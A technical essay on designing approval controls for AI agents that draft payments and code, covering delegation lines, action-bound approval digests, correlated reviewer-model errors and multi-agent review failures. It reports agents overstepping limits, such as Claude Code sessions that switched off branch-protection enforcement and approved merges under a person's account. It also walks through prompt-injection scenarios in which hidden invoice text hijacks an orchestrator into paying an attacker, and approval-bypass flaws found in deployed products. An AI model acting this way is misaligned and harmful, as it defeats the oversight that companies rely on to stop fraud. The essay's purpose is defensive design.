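Suppose the company drops its ban on agents releasing payments. An agent may now approve a payment that a different agent drafted, and the finance system then sends the money. The orchestrator may draft payments and create an approval agent, but it can't approve anything itself. It creates one sub-agent to draft and another to approve. Neither receives more than the task's ceiling allows, so both delegations pass the subset rule. Hidden text in an invoice then hijacks the orchestrator, which tells the drafter to prepare a €4,800 payment to the attacker's account and the approver to accept it.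 The finance system sends the money because the drafter and the approver are different agents.

The orchestrator effectively holds both duties. The formula with *k* = 2 does not detect this if *P(orchestrator)* lists only "draft payments" and "create agents", because Li and colleagues assume that holding one permission never implies holding another. Here, the right to create an approver implies the power to get a payment approved. AuthorityLens would not detect the problem either. It would report two parties, because it treats creating an agent as preparation and counts only the principals needed for the payment itself.

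Saltzer and Schroeder explained in 1975 why a list of current permissions doesn't show whether a user could ever read a file. An administrator must check whether the user has access now, can change who has access, or can change who may make that change. The second check is enough to reveal the problem with the orchestrator, which can change who has access.

People can exploit the same gap. *On the Security of Delegation in Access Control Systems* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2008) describes a company in which two different treasurers must prepare and approve each cheque. Alice, a treasurer, temporarily transfers her role to Bob, a clerk, who prepares a cheque for her. She then takes the role back and approves the cheque. The system allows this because two different people each held the treasurer role when they acted, even though only one treasurer's authority was involved.

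The test Wang and colleagues propose for such cases is that delegation within a group should never let the group complete a task it couldn't complete before. Alice and Bob fail because only one of them was a treasurer and the cheque needed two. The orchestrator and its sub-agents also fail because none of them could approve a payment until the orchestrator created the approver.

Wang and colleagues propose checking where each right came from. When Bob uses a role Alice delegated to him, the system treats the step as Alice's, so her later approval would count as a second step by the same person. A stricter version also requires different people to perform the two steps. This adds little overhead, because the system records only one more name per step. But Wang and colleagues assume that someone who receives a right can't pass it on, whereas agents often pass rights on.

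### Separate lines of authority

With longer chains, the system has to compare the whole line behind each right. Let *L(draft)* contain the agent that drafted the payment and every principal that passed the drafting right down to it. *L(approve)* is the same set for the approval. The rule is:

*L(draft) ∩ L(approve) = ∅*

The company that first assigns the rights doesn't count as an overlap, since it appears in every line. In the attack, the orchestrator appears in both lines, so the finance system refuses the payment.

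This version still has a gap. Suppose the treasurer gives the approver its approval right, but the orchestrator created the approver and wrote its instructions. The two rights come from separate sources, but the orchestrator can tell the approver to accept everything. So each line also needs to include whoever created an agent in it or can change that agent's instructions. The table compares the usual check with both versions of the rule.

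| Arrangement | Different agents or people | Separate sources of rights | Separate sources and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator creates the drafter and the approver and gives each its right | allowed | refused | refused |
| Orchestrator creates both, but the treasurer grants the approval right | allowed | allowed | refused |
| Orchestrator creates the drafter, and the treasurer sets up and instructs the approver | allowed | allowed | allowed |
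| Alice lends Bob her role, takes it back and approves his draft | allowed | refused | refused |
| The treasurer has an agent draft a payment and approves it personally | allowed | refused | refused |

The last arrangement is very common. When Codex asks its user to approve an action, it is usually working for that same user. The approval protects the user from Codex's mistakes, but it doesn't protect a company from a dishonest user, who can request a false payment and then approve it. A company that worries only about agents can leave people out of the lines, and the treasurer's approval then passes. But Alice's cheque passes too, so a company that also worries about fraud has to count people.

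The check must use the lines as they stood when each step happened. Suppose the orchestrator drafts a payment at 10:10, loses its drafting right at 10:20 and receives an approval right from the treasurer at 10:30. A check of current rights at 10:30 finds no conflict, and would miss Dana's change of role for the same reason. If the finance system stores the drafting line with the payment, it still finds the orchestrator in both the drafting line and the approval line.

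Signed token chains and the nested names in OAuth tokens contain some of the information needed to tell whether two parties are separate. Neither shows who wrote an agent's instructions, and an agent with two keys could appear as two principals. The finance system would need a register that ties every key to one agent and every agent to its creator. L3M's ledger of agents, their parents and the grants issued to them would supply much of this information. L3M also forbids agents to grant rights to themselves, but that wouldn't stop the orchestrator from giving the approval right to a sub-agent.

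One administrator could also defeat the rule by giving the orchestrator's owner an approval agent from a supposedly separate line. The prescription regulation addresses this by requiring two people to grant access, and a company could do the same for approval rights.

A simpler arrangement is to let only people approve. In L3M, an agent may edit a build script, but only a person can approve it for unreviewed use, so no agent can pass that right to another. The original invoice task works the same way, because company policy bars every agent from releasing payments. But a person then has to deal with every draft, which may be reasonable for 40 invoices but not for 40,000. A company with that many would need an approving agent set up and controlled by somebody outside the orchestrator's line. Even then, the drafter's text could mislead the approver, especially if both run on the same model.

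## Approvals tied to one exact action

An approval is a recorded decision by an authorized principal that lets a specific proposed action proceed. A separate approver protects the company only if the payment that reaches the bank is the one they approved. Time usually passes between the approval and the action, and in the meantime the draft payment can change or someone can reuse the approval.

### From proposal to effect

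Jing splits responsibility for an action among four roles. A proposer drafts the action but can't carry it out. A gate compares the draft with a policy, then allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor holds the necessary privileges and acts only on approved drafts. An auditor reviews the record later and reports anything left unresolved.

In the invoice task, the accounts-payable agent is the proposer, and the finance system's rules and the treasurer together form the gate. The payment service, conventional software that sends instructions to the bank, is the executor. An accountant audits the record the next morning. The agent never releases money, so the arrangement complies with company policy.

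The agent also must not be able to bypass the approval step. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called SUDP in which a custodian keeps the service credentials, so an agent that skips approval has none to act with. The custodian runs an operation only if it matches the description the user approved.

The auditor needs information from before, during and after the action. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend recording the proposed action and its predicted effects beforehand, the approver's identity and the rechecked conditions at execution, and the observed effects afterwards. The accountant can then compare the record with the bank statement instead of relying on the agent's report. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, would require records that reveal any tampering and identify the agent, the user it acted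 for, the resource, the action, the decision and the time.

### A payment whose account number changes

At 10:20, the agent drafts a payment of €4,800 to Alder for invoice A-112, to an account ending in 2046. The treasurer approves it at 10:30. At 10:35, hidden text in another invoice leads the agent to change the account to an attacker's, ending in 7731. At 10:40, the payment service looks up payment 112, finds an approval and sends the money to the attacker. If the approval is still valid at 10:45, a second request sends another €4,800.

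To prevent the change, the system can store a digest, a cryptographic hash of the whole payment, with the approval. To prevent the second payment, the system can mark the approval as used. The payment service then sends payment *p* under approval *a* only if:

*H(p) = digest(a) and used(a) = no*

Here *H* is the hash function. As with a shared counter, the service must check both conditions and set *used(a)* to "yes" in one indivisible step. European payment standards from 2018 already require something similar. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports that these standards tie a payer's authentication code to the amount and the payee, and that changing either invalidates the code.

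The system must also write each payment in a fixed format before computing its digest, because "4800" and "4800.00" produce different digests. Kodathala and colleagues found such a mismatch in a Microsoft approval design, where three of five sample decimal numbers would produce a different digest in another programming language. The mismatch would block legitimate actions but wouldn't let false ones through.

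A digest protects only what is in the payment. Suppose the draft says "account on file for Alder" instead of giving an account number, and someone changes that account in the supplier register after the approval. The digest still matches, but the money goes to the new account. To prevent this, the system can fill in the number before the treasurer sees the draft, or it can store the version of Alder's record with the approval and check that it is still current before paying. The table compares the safeguards.

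| After the approval | Approval names only payment 112 | Digest | Digest, marked used | Digest, marked used, supplier record rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | correct payment | correct payment | correct payment | correct payment |
| The agent changes the account number | wrong account paid | refused | refused | refused |
| The service receives the request twice | paid twice | paid twice | paid once | paid once |
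| The draft refers to the account on file, which changes | wrong account paid | wrong account paid | wrong account paid | refused |

Deployed products have had both kinds of mismatch. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories for flaws that Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code have since fixed. In 12, the approval didn't cover the action that ran, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the approval remained in force after a relevant fact changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

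Santos-Grueiro argues that the system must check the approval in the same step that produces the effect, since any earlier check leaves a gap between the check and the effect. When separate services handle approvals and payments, the approval service can issue a short-lived reservation for the exact payment. The payment service uses up the reservation as it pays.

Checking each condition separately can also authorize an action that no valid approval covers. Suppose the treasurer approves version 7 of a draft, then approves version 8, then withdraws the second approval. One check looks for a live approval and finds the one for version 7. Another looks for an approval of the current version and finds the withdrawn one for version 8. Both checks pass, even though no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single approval to satisfy every condition.

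*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies the late check to agents that work in a web browser, where a page can alter a form after the user clicks "approve". It records the recipient and the amount, compares them with the request as it leaves the browser, and prompts the user again if either differs. That would catch the change in Alder's account number but miss a changed invoice number, which a digest of the whole payment would catch.

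Marking an approval as used can fail too. Kodathala and colleagues audited the approval mechanisms of ten agent frameworks and protocols. In five of these mechanisms, an approval worked again if someone restored the agent's saved state to an earlier point, because this erased the mark. The payment service should therefore store the mark in its own records, and set it before contacting the bank. If the service then crashes, someone has to ask the bank whether the payment went through, but if it set the mark afterwards, a crash could lead to a second payment.

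### Jing's 313 cases

Jing measured how well the four roles protect an agent that controls a computer. The 313 test cases were 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised attacks, 31 attempts to tamper with an approval or the action it covered, and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. Jing ran them against eight variants of the system. The table shows five of them, tested on the 117 disguised attacks that could run.

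| Variant | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate checks the text of each command | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles, and the executor rechecks the file before running it | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Rechecking the file made no difference to these attacks because they don't alter a file after approval, but it raised the share of the 31 tampering cases that were blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. The sandbox had a large effect on disguised attacks and none on tampering.

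The six refused tasks were all blocked by a mismatch between two settings. The gate allowed work in the project folder and a temporary area, while the sandbox allowed changes only in the session's working folder. Aligning the two settings should allow most of the blocked work to go through.

The 7.7% figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing also ran 94 of the attacks in the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect. The two rates are close, but none of the five attacks that worked was among the five the simulation had predicted. The simulation may therefore estimate the overall rate fairly well, but it is poor at predicting which attacks will work.

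The comparison with models that had only a written instruction to seek approval also needs caution. Those models permitted 349 of 447 dangerous operations (78.1%). But in Jing's main figures, a request for approval counts as permission, on the assumption that a hijacked agent would answer its own request. A model that correctly stopped to ask could therefore count as a failure. With a person present to answer, models given the instruction would probably permit fewer dangerous operations. The full system, scored in the same way, has a "false allow" rate of 23.0%, which matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations. The gap is still large, though the models judged a smaller sample of cases.

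Jing is the sole author, and the experiment covers one implementation on one Windows computer. It excludes colluding agents and doesn't test how well people judge the actions the gate refers to them. The result is good evidence that enforcement outside the model helps, but weak evidence for the exact rates another company should expect.

### The defects that testing found

The tests also uncovered four defects that Jing's design review had missed, two of which concerned the approvals. At first, the system checked that the stated intent matched the approved intent, but not that the file about to run was the approved file. In an end-to-end test, two of seven altered files deleted a decoy that the system should have protected. After Jing bound the approval to the file's exact bytes, none of the seven ran.

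The system also blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. Making each approval single-use raised that to 100%. The executor now records the use itself, so a failure in a later reporting step can't make the approval valid again.

Another defect left the auditor with an incomplete record. When several processes wrote to it at once, some entries disappeared without an error. The loss was 9.66% with two writers and 31.32% with eight. A lock that admitted one writer at a time eliminated the loss but made each write about 4.5 times slower. A company with three payment drafters could easily have this problem without noticing, because the accountant would see a tidy record with no sign that payments were missing.

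The remaining defect was a programming error that made two kinds of request always fail. The system treated the failure as a refusal and so appeared stricter than it was. Jing concludes that tests should carry out real actions against decoys, because a log of decisions can look correct while the system does something else.

### Writing, approving and running in L3M

L3M, the Amazon system that lets only a person approve an agent's build script, ties that approval to the script's exact content. The approval, or "blessing", stores a hash of the script, the files it includes and the other scripts it calls, in a place that no agent session can change. Any edit to this content withdraws the blessing, and L3M then won't run the commands. L3M also accepts no additional arguments from the model.

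Unlike the treasurer's approval, a blessing covers any number of runs. This is reasonable because repeating a build rarely does harm, whereas paying the same invoice twice does. But the hash doesn't cover the source code that the commands compile, which an agent may still be able to edit.

For larger builds, Eisenach and colleagues propose splitting the work between two agents. The builder can write and compile code but can't run the finished program. The runner can run the program but can't alter it, and can save files only in a new output folder. The agent that created both of them gives the runner the program's digest, so nobody can swap in a different program unnoticed. If hidden text hijacks the builder, the harmful program can't run before that handover. The build itself still needs a sandbox, because compiling a program can execute some of its code. L3M doesn't require two agents,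 so a company has to set up this division itself.

### A click in the agent's own window

Many agents ask for approval in the same window where they chat with the user. The click then goes to the program that is about to act, so an attacker who controls that program can fake the approval. Under the IETF draft, such a confirmation "MUST be bound to a verifiable authorization grant" from the authorization server before it counts as authorization.

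Kasselman and colleagues suggest using a standard called CIBA to obtain that grant. The agent sends its request to the authorization server, which notifies the treasurer by phone. The treasurer approves or refuses on the phone, and the server issues a token only after an approval. The agent never handles the treasurer's login and can't fabricate the answer. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that CIBA fits poorly when the need for confirmation arises mid-task, and that this may require further standards work. An IETF working group has adopted their draft and replaced it with its own version, according to the draft's status page.

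The rule ensures that the approval is genuine, but not that it applies to one exact action. If the treasurer's click produces a token labeled `payments:release`, the payment still goes through even if the account number has changed. The token also needs to include the payment's details, as a structured authorization request can. The draft recommends transaction tokens for calls between a company's internal services, partly because they stop working if details such as the amount change.

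Current agent frameworks mostly leave it to developers to tie each approval to one exact action. Kodathala and colleagues found no framework that produces an approval record an outside party could verify. They were able to test eight approval mechanisms to see whether an action could be changed after it was approved. Three ran only the approved action, and in a fourth, only someone who could edit its stored data could change the action. In the other four, another program or a stored history could change what ran.

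The evidence for approving on a phone is weaker than the evidence for binding each approval to one exact action. Kodathala and colleagues compared approval on a phone with a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer and found no measurable benefit from the phone. But their tests never let the attacker control the computer's display, which is the main situation where a phone would help.

### What the approver needs to see

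A digest can faithfully protect the wrong payment if the treasurer approves a misleading description. The approval request should therefore come from conventional software that reads the actual payment. For Alder's invoice, it could look like this:

```
PAY €4,800.00 to Alder
Account:        ends 7731   DIFFERENT FROM THE ACCOUNT ON FILE (ends 2046)
Invoice:        A-112, €4,800.00 owed, nothing paid so far
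Can be undone:  no

Explanation written by the agent, not checked:
"Routine payment to a regular supplier."
```

The comparison with the account on file matters because few treasurers know their suppliers' account numbers by heart. Kodathala and colleagues similarly flag any recipient the user has never paid or written to.

In one study, 15 language models acted as approvers for 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw a card built from the actual call. In one attack, the agent described an email accurately but left out an additional recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card.

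The card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none when they saw only the description. Most of these refusals occurred because the test used placeholder text instead of real messages. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

Cards that leave out details stop fewer attacks. In simulations with an approver who sometimes overlooks differences, 20% of attacks got through when cards showed only the payee and the amount, compared with 6% for full cards. The agent's explanation can also undo the benefit of a full card. With a simulated approver who always believed the agent, attacks that relied on a false description succeeded 54% of the time with or without the full card. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. The language models weren't misled in this way, but none of the tests involved people. Until some do, it seems prudent to hide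 the explanation unless the approver asks for it.

### One approval for several calls

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys how much a single approval covers in current systems. Most production systems request approval for each command or call. Some research systems request one approval for a batch of related actions or for a whole plan. The coding agent Devin requests approval for its plan and again for the finished code. An approval can also cover a whole session, as with Claude Code's "always allow".

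A batch loses the least precision. Suppose the agent has drafted eight payments that total €19,000. The treasurer can review all eight on one screen and approve them together, and the system can store one digest for the list:

*D = H(h₁, h₂, …, h₈)*

Each *hᵢ* is the digest of one payment. Adding, removing or changing a payment changes *D*. If the system also keeps the individual digests and separately marks each payment as used, it can send the seven unchanged payments when only the eighth has changed. It shouldn't do this when the actions depend on one another. If one step cancels an insurance policy and the next buys its replacement, a change to the second should stop both.

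A plan is less precise because the agent fills in the details after approval. For example, "Pay the invoices that match their purchase orders" doesn't specify an account number or an amount. Approving the plan helps catch a bad approach early, but the payments still need their own approval, much as Devin asks for approval again when the code is finished.

Approvals that cover future calls need firm limits. In Kodathala and colleagues' system, a user can choose to "allow similar" actions. The approval caps the amount and the length of any free text, and fixes every other argument, including recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses. It works only for one tool in one session, it expires, and it limits the number of uses and the total amount. A separate limit requires a new approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes, so an agent can't avoid review by splitting a large payment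 into small ones.

Under Santos-Grueiro's rule, a standing permission such as "always allow" is acceptable if the system derives a specific approval for each action from a recorded scope that covers the action's entire input. "Always allow payments to Alder" would fail because it doesn't specify the account number. "Allow payments to Alder's account ending in 2046, up to €500 each and €2,000 this month, for invoices that match an order" could pass.

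Whether broader approvals are safer depends partly on the approver. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, an attacker tried to extend an approval to a different recipient. When the approver read the card but sometimes missed a changed recipient, offering "allow similar" cut the attack success rate from 20% to zero, because the system had already locked the recipient. When the approver often clicked without reading, the same option raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless click also approved later uses.

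Referring fewer actions to a person also saves the approver's time. In a test of L3M on 37 tasks, the agent and a reviewing model resolved most questions about shell commands without a person, and only 2.4% of the reviewed commands would have been referred to one. In about 6% of cases, the agent switched to a safer tool that needed no approval. The review added roughly 85% more model calls and a median of 8.6 seconds per reviewed command. This extra computation and delay are a small burden compared with taking up a treasurer's time, provided the reviewing model catches the commands that a person would have refused.

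## When two AI systems count as two parties

A reviewing model can save a treasurer time, but it protects the company only if it refuses the payments that the treasurer would have refused. The argument for treating it as a second party has four premises:

- The reviewer has its own identity and credentials.
- It sees evidence that the proposing agent didn't write.
- It doesn't make the same mistakes as the proposing agent.
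- The proposing agent can't direct it.

A finance system can check credentials automatically and compare the lines of authority behind a draft and its approval. Neither check shows whether the two agents would misread the same invoice.

### What shared mistakes cost

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 payments an agent drafts are harmful. A reviewer that misses 10% of the harmful drafts lets 2 through. A reviewer that shares enough of the agent's mistakes to miss 60% lets 12 through. The company makes six times as many harmful payments in the second case, even though the two agents have separate credentials in both.

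A company should test the reviewer on mistakes that the agent has actually made. If it uses bad drafts written by its staff instead, it may find that the reviewer misses 10%. In use, however, the reviewer sees bad drafts whose faults the agent's own model failed to detect, and a reviewer running on the same model is more likely to miss those too.

A reviewer's mistakes do less harm when they differ from the agent's. Suppose the agent misreads a blurred invoice for €1,800 as €4,800. If the reviewer reads the invoice before seeing the draft and misreads it as €1,300, the amounts differ and the finance system can hold the payment. The draft passes only if both make the same mistake:

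*miss rate = q × s*

The miss rate is *q* × *s*, where *q* is the chance that the reviewer also misreads an invoice that the agent misread, and *s* is the chance that their wrong answers match. If *q* is 75% and *s* is 80%, the miss rate is 60%. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so *s* is always 100%. Asking the reviewer for the amount is therefore safer than asking whether €4,800 is correct.

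### How often models make the same mistake

Models give the same wrong answers much more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second collection, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. These percentages are estimates of *s*, because they cover only the questions that both models got wrong.

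Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. In the first collection, models from the same company matched on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy. Accuracy made a bigger difference, with more accurate models making more similar errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A company that upgrades both its agents will probably see fewer mistakes, but the two agents may share more of those that remain.

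Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim:

*F = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))*

Each *p* is the share of false claims that one checker accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, *ρ* is 0 and only the first term remains. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families. They mostly used probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The table applies the formula to those two correlations, using invented error rates.

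| First checker's error rate | Second checker's error rate | Correlation | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |

In this example, halving one checker's error rate helps more than switching to a different family. The measured benefit of switching was also small. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another kind of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would learn more from testing a particular pair than from checking who made each model. The models judged fixed claims in these tests, but Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

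Their method can also reveal some shared errors when nobody knows the right answers. A company could ask both agents whether "the account matches the register" and, separately, whether "the account differs from the register". If both agents accept both statements, they share an error. If both accept only the false statement, the test misses the error because their answers are consistent. Such tests exposed 5% to 78% of shared errors, depending on how the researchers read the models' judgements.

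Adding more reviewers helps only if the company combines their answers well. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so an approval system could catch more errors by sending a draft to a person whenever any reviewer objects. On these questions, all 15 models could agree on a wrong answer at most 1.6% of the time, though the person might have to review many needless objections.

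### When a model reviews its own kind of work

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference bias as a model's tendency to favour its own responses when it acts as a judge. One explanation is familiarity, since a model can easily predict its own wording. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this by comparing a judge's own outputs with equally predictable outputs from other models, using a ratio where values above 1 indicate self-preference. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 for programming tasks and 1.03 for health questions. For programming outputs that the judge recognised as its own, it was 1.88. The bias could therefore matter a great deal when one instance of a model reviews another instance's code, but very little for some other work.

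An AI judge can be too generous even without recognising its own writing. When Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It marked wrong answers as correct because it would have given the same answers. Similarly, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal argument that, if two sources are wrong equally often, the one whose errors match the receiving model's own does more harm, because the model is more likely to adopt those errors.

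The reviewer should therefore work out the amount and the account independently, before it sees the agent's draft or explanation. It also needs evidence from outside the invoice, such as the purchase order and the supplier register, because hidden text in the invoice can mislead both the agent and the reviewer.

### Four possible pairs

The table applies the premises to four common pairs, where the second member reviews the first.

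| Proposer and reviewer | Own identity | Own evidence | Different mistakes | Free from direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two instances of one model | if each has its own credentials | if the reviewer fetches its own records | unlikely | if someone else instructs the reviewer |
| Two models from one company | if each has its own credentials | if the reviewer fetches its own records | sometimes, so test the pair | if someone else instructs the reviewer |
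| An agent and its sub-agent | possible | only if the agent can't choose what it sees | unlikely with the same model | no |
| An agent and the person who instructed it | only if the agent doesn't use the person's account | if the person checks the sources | often, unless the person relies on the agent's summary | the person directs the agent |

Two instances of one model can meet every premise of separation of duties except that their mistakes are independent. One instance can still catch the other's random mistakes, but it is a weak defence against a misleading invoice that the model reliably misreads. A sub-agent is an even weaker check on the agent that created it, because that agent also writes its instructions.

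In the last pair, the person may well catch the agent's mistakes, but the approval gives no protection if the person's own goal was mistaken or dishonest.

### GitHub's rule on approving an agent's code

GitHub, a service where developers store and review code, treats an agent and the person who instructs it as one party. Developers propose code changes through pull requests, and many repositories require another person's approval before anyone can merge them. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that when Copilot, the company's coding agent, finishes a task and asks the user for a review, that user's approval doesn't count toward the required number, so another reviewer must approve. GitHub's earlier wording expressly applied the rule to anyone who had asked Copilot for the change. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* says the rule is meant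 to ensure "an independent review before merge".

The other reviewer may not always have to be a person. According to GitHub, Copilot's code review feature gives Copilot's agent a "second opinion" on its code by default. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended full reviews to pull requests that the agent opens. A few days later, it let administrators count Copilot's approvals toward the required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). This option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. New changes cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a person's. It is unclear from the announcement whether Copilot's approval can count when Copilot's agent wrote the code. If it can, the rule excludes the person who requested the change but allows a reviewer that may make the same mistakes as the agent.

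Since November, Copilot's "balanced" reviews have used three models to review code and a fourth to combine their findings, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). This could catch more faults, particularly if the fourth model keeps an objection that only one reviewer raised.

In Anthropic's review product, *Claude Approvals*, which is in public beta, a company sets how many people must approve changes to each part of its code, and the author of a change can be one of them. If a rule requires one person, nobody but the author has to look at the change. If it requires none, a change written by a bot can merge without any person looking at it. A company can also let Claude approve changes without first requiring a review. These settings may be reasonable for test files, but a company that needs a second party has to require approval from a person other than the author.

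Even GitHub's rule depends on the agent using its own account. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a financial software startup whose technical lead, Manji, ran many Claude Code sessions through a personal GitHub account. From 3 to 16 October, there were 263 merges into the main codebase, excluding those by an automatic updating tool, and all had an approval from an account other than the author's. But 71 of them (27%) relied only on an approval submitted by one of Manji's agent sessions. GitHub recorded each of these approvals as an ordinary approval by Manji.

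Some of those approvals relayed a decision Manji had made, while others were decided by an agent told to review the code critically. Manji kept no record of which were which. The account could also change the rules protecting the main codebase, and before October agents had switched off enforcement for individual merges. To fix this, the company would have to give each agent its own account that cannot change or disable those rules, and record who made each decision as well as who submitted it.

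### Why reviews failed in teams of agents

Review can also fail when no agent is hostile and each has its own role. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that used the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both targets. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders. The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

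With Claude Mythos Preview, software built by the ordinary teams caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than software built by single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's result on one task poorly predicted its result on the other.

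Srinivasan and colleagues tried three forms of review: a dedicated reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everyone. A coder couldn't finish a piece of work until its reviewer approved it. None of the three reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to test the effect on the whole system and reject anything unsafe.

Results were better when the manager named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished system and allowed to change any file. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 points over the ordinary team, averaged across models, though the results were uneven with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. Having the manager set out the safety requirements in a document raised it by 15 points, and doing both raised it by 32. Doing both was also the most reliable choice for the recommender, but it still left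 a gap of 8 points with Opus 4.6.

The main explanation for the sepsis results is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A model checked the agents' transcripts for whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Those three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. The evidence was weaker for the recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

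Every reviewer used the same model as the agent it reviewed, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a different model would have done better. The results do show that separate roles aren't enough when nobody is responsible for the outcome. But a safety lead that can change any file is both an author and a reviewer, which would break the two-party rule for payments. A company could instead make one agent responsible for checking the whole batch of drafts and let it hold payments but not edit them. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test a lead with those limits.

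### What a person adds

A person can use evidence that no agent has, for example by phoning a supplier about a new bank account. Both engineers Manji surveyed said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the changed code. One of them also used review agents, checked their findings and then decided whether to approve the change. Someone who works this way may still approve a change with a problem that the agents didn't report.

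The share of requests that people accept is a poor measure of how carefully they read them. If 20 of 1,000 payment drafts are harmful, a careful treasurer who catches 18 of them and refuses no good ones accepts 98.2% of the drafts. A treasurer who approves everything without reading accepts 100% and catches none. A high acceptance rate could mean that the approver is tired or that the agent is good. To find out which, the company could occasionally add fake harmful drafts that can't move money and count how many the treasurer approves.

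People can spend more time on each approval request when there are fewer requests, but some ways of cutting requests only remove protection. In the configurations Chen and colleagues compared, Gemini's "Yolo" mode removes nearly all confirmations without limiting what the agent can do, whereas its planning mode removes them by preventing the agent from causing most outcomes.

A company can also reserve people's attention for risky work. Anthropic gives the example of requiring two people to review changes to billing code but only one for test data that has passed an automatic review. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a team at Anthropic that looks for the minimum human review time that doesn't increase incidents or the number of changes it has to undo. This is a sensible way to adjust review for common, reversible mistakes, but it suits payments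 less well because a company may see no increase in incidents for months and then lose money it can't recover.

### Choosing between a rule, a model and a person

The three kinds of approver fail in different ways, as the table shows for the invoice task.

| Approver | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | every draft that breaks a stated limit, such as a bank account that differs from the register | a false invoice that meets every limit, or a case nobody foresaw |
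| Second model | problems that require reading, such as an invoice for goods nobody ordered | mistakes it shares with the drafting agent, and hidden text that misleads both |
| Person | facts outside the system, such as a supplier's answer on the phone | details in a long queue, or anything left out of a summary the person trusts |

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time and is unaffected by persuasive text, but it can block good work when its limits are wrong, as the mismatched settings did in Jing's tests. A model can handle cases that no rule anticipated, but it may answer the same case differently on another run. A person is the slowest of the three, but only a person can be held accountable for the decision.

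For most payments, it makes sense to apply the rules first, then the reviewing model, and to send the treasurer whatever either rejects, along with payments to new bank accounts and unusually large payments. This order has a weakness, because the treasurer doesn't see bad drafts that the model accepts. With a 60% miss rate, 12 of the 20 bad drafts would bypass the treasurer unless a rule caught them.

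The company can partly make up for this by also sending the treasurer a random sample of accepted drafts before the money leaves. If the model rejects no good drafts, it accepts 992 of the 1,000, and a sample of 50 will contain a bad one in slightly under half of batches. The sample is too small to protect each batch, but after several batches the treasurer would know that the reviewer was missing far more than 10%.

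## Expiry and revocation of credentials, grants and approvals

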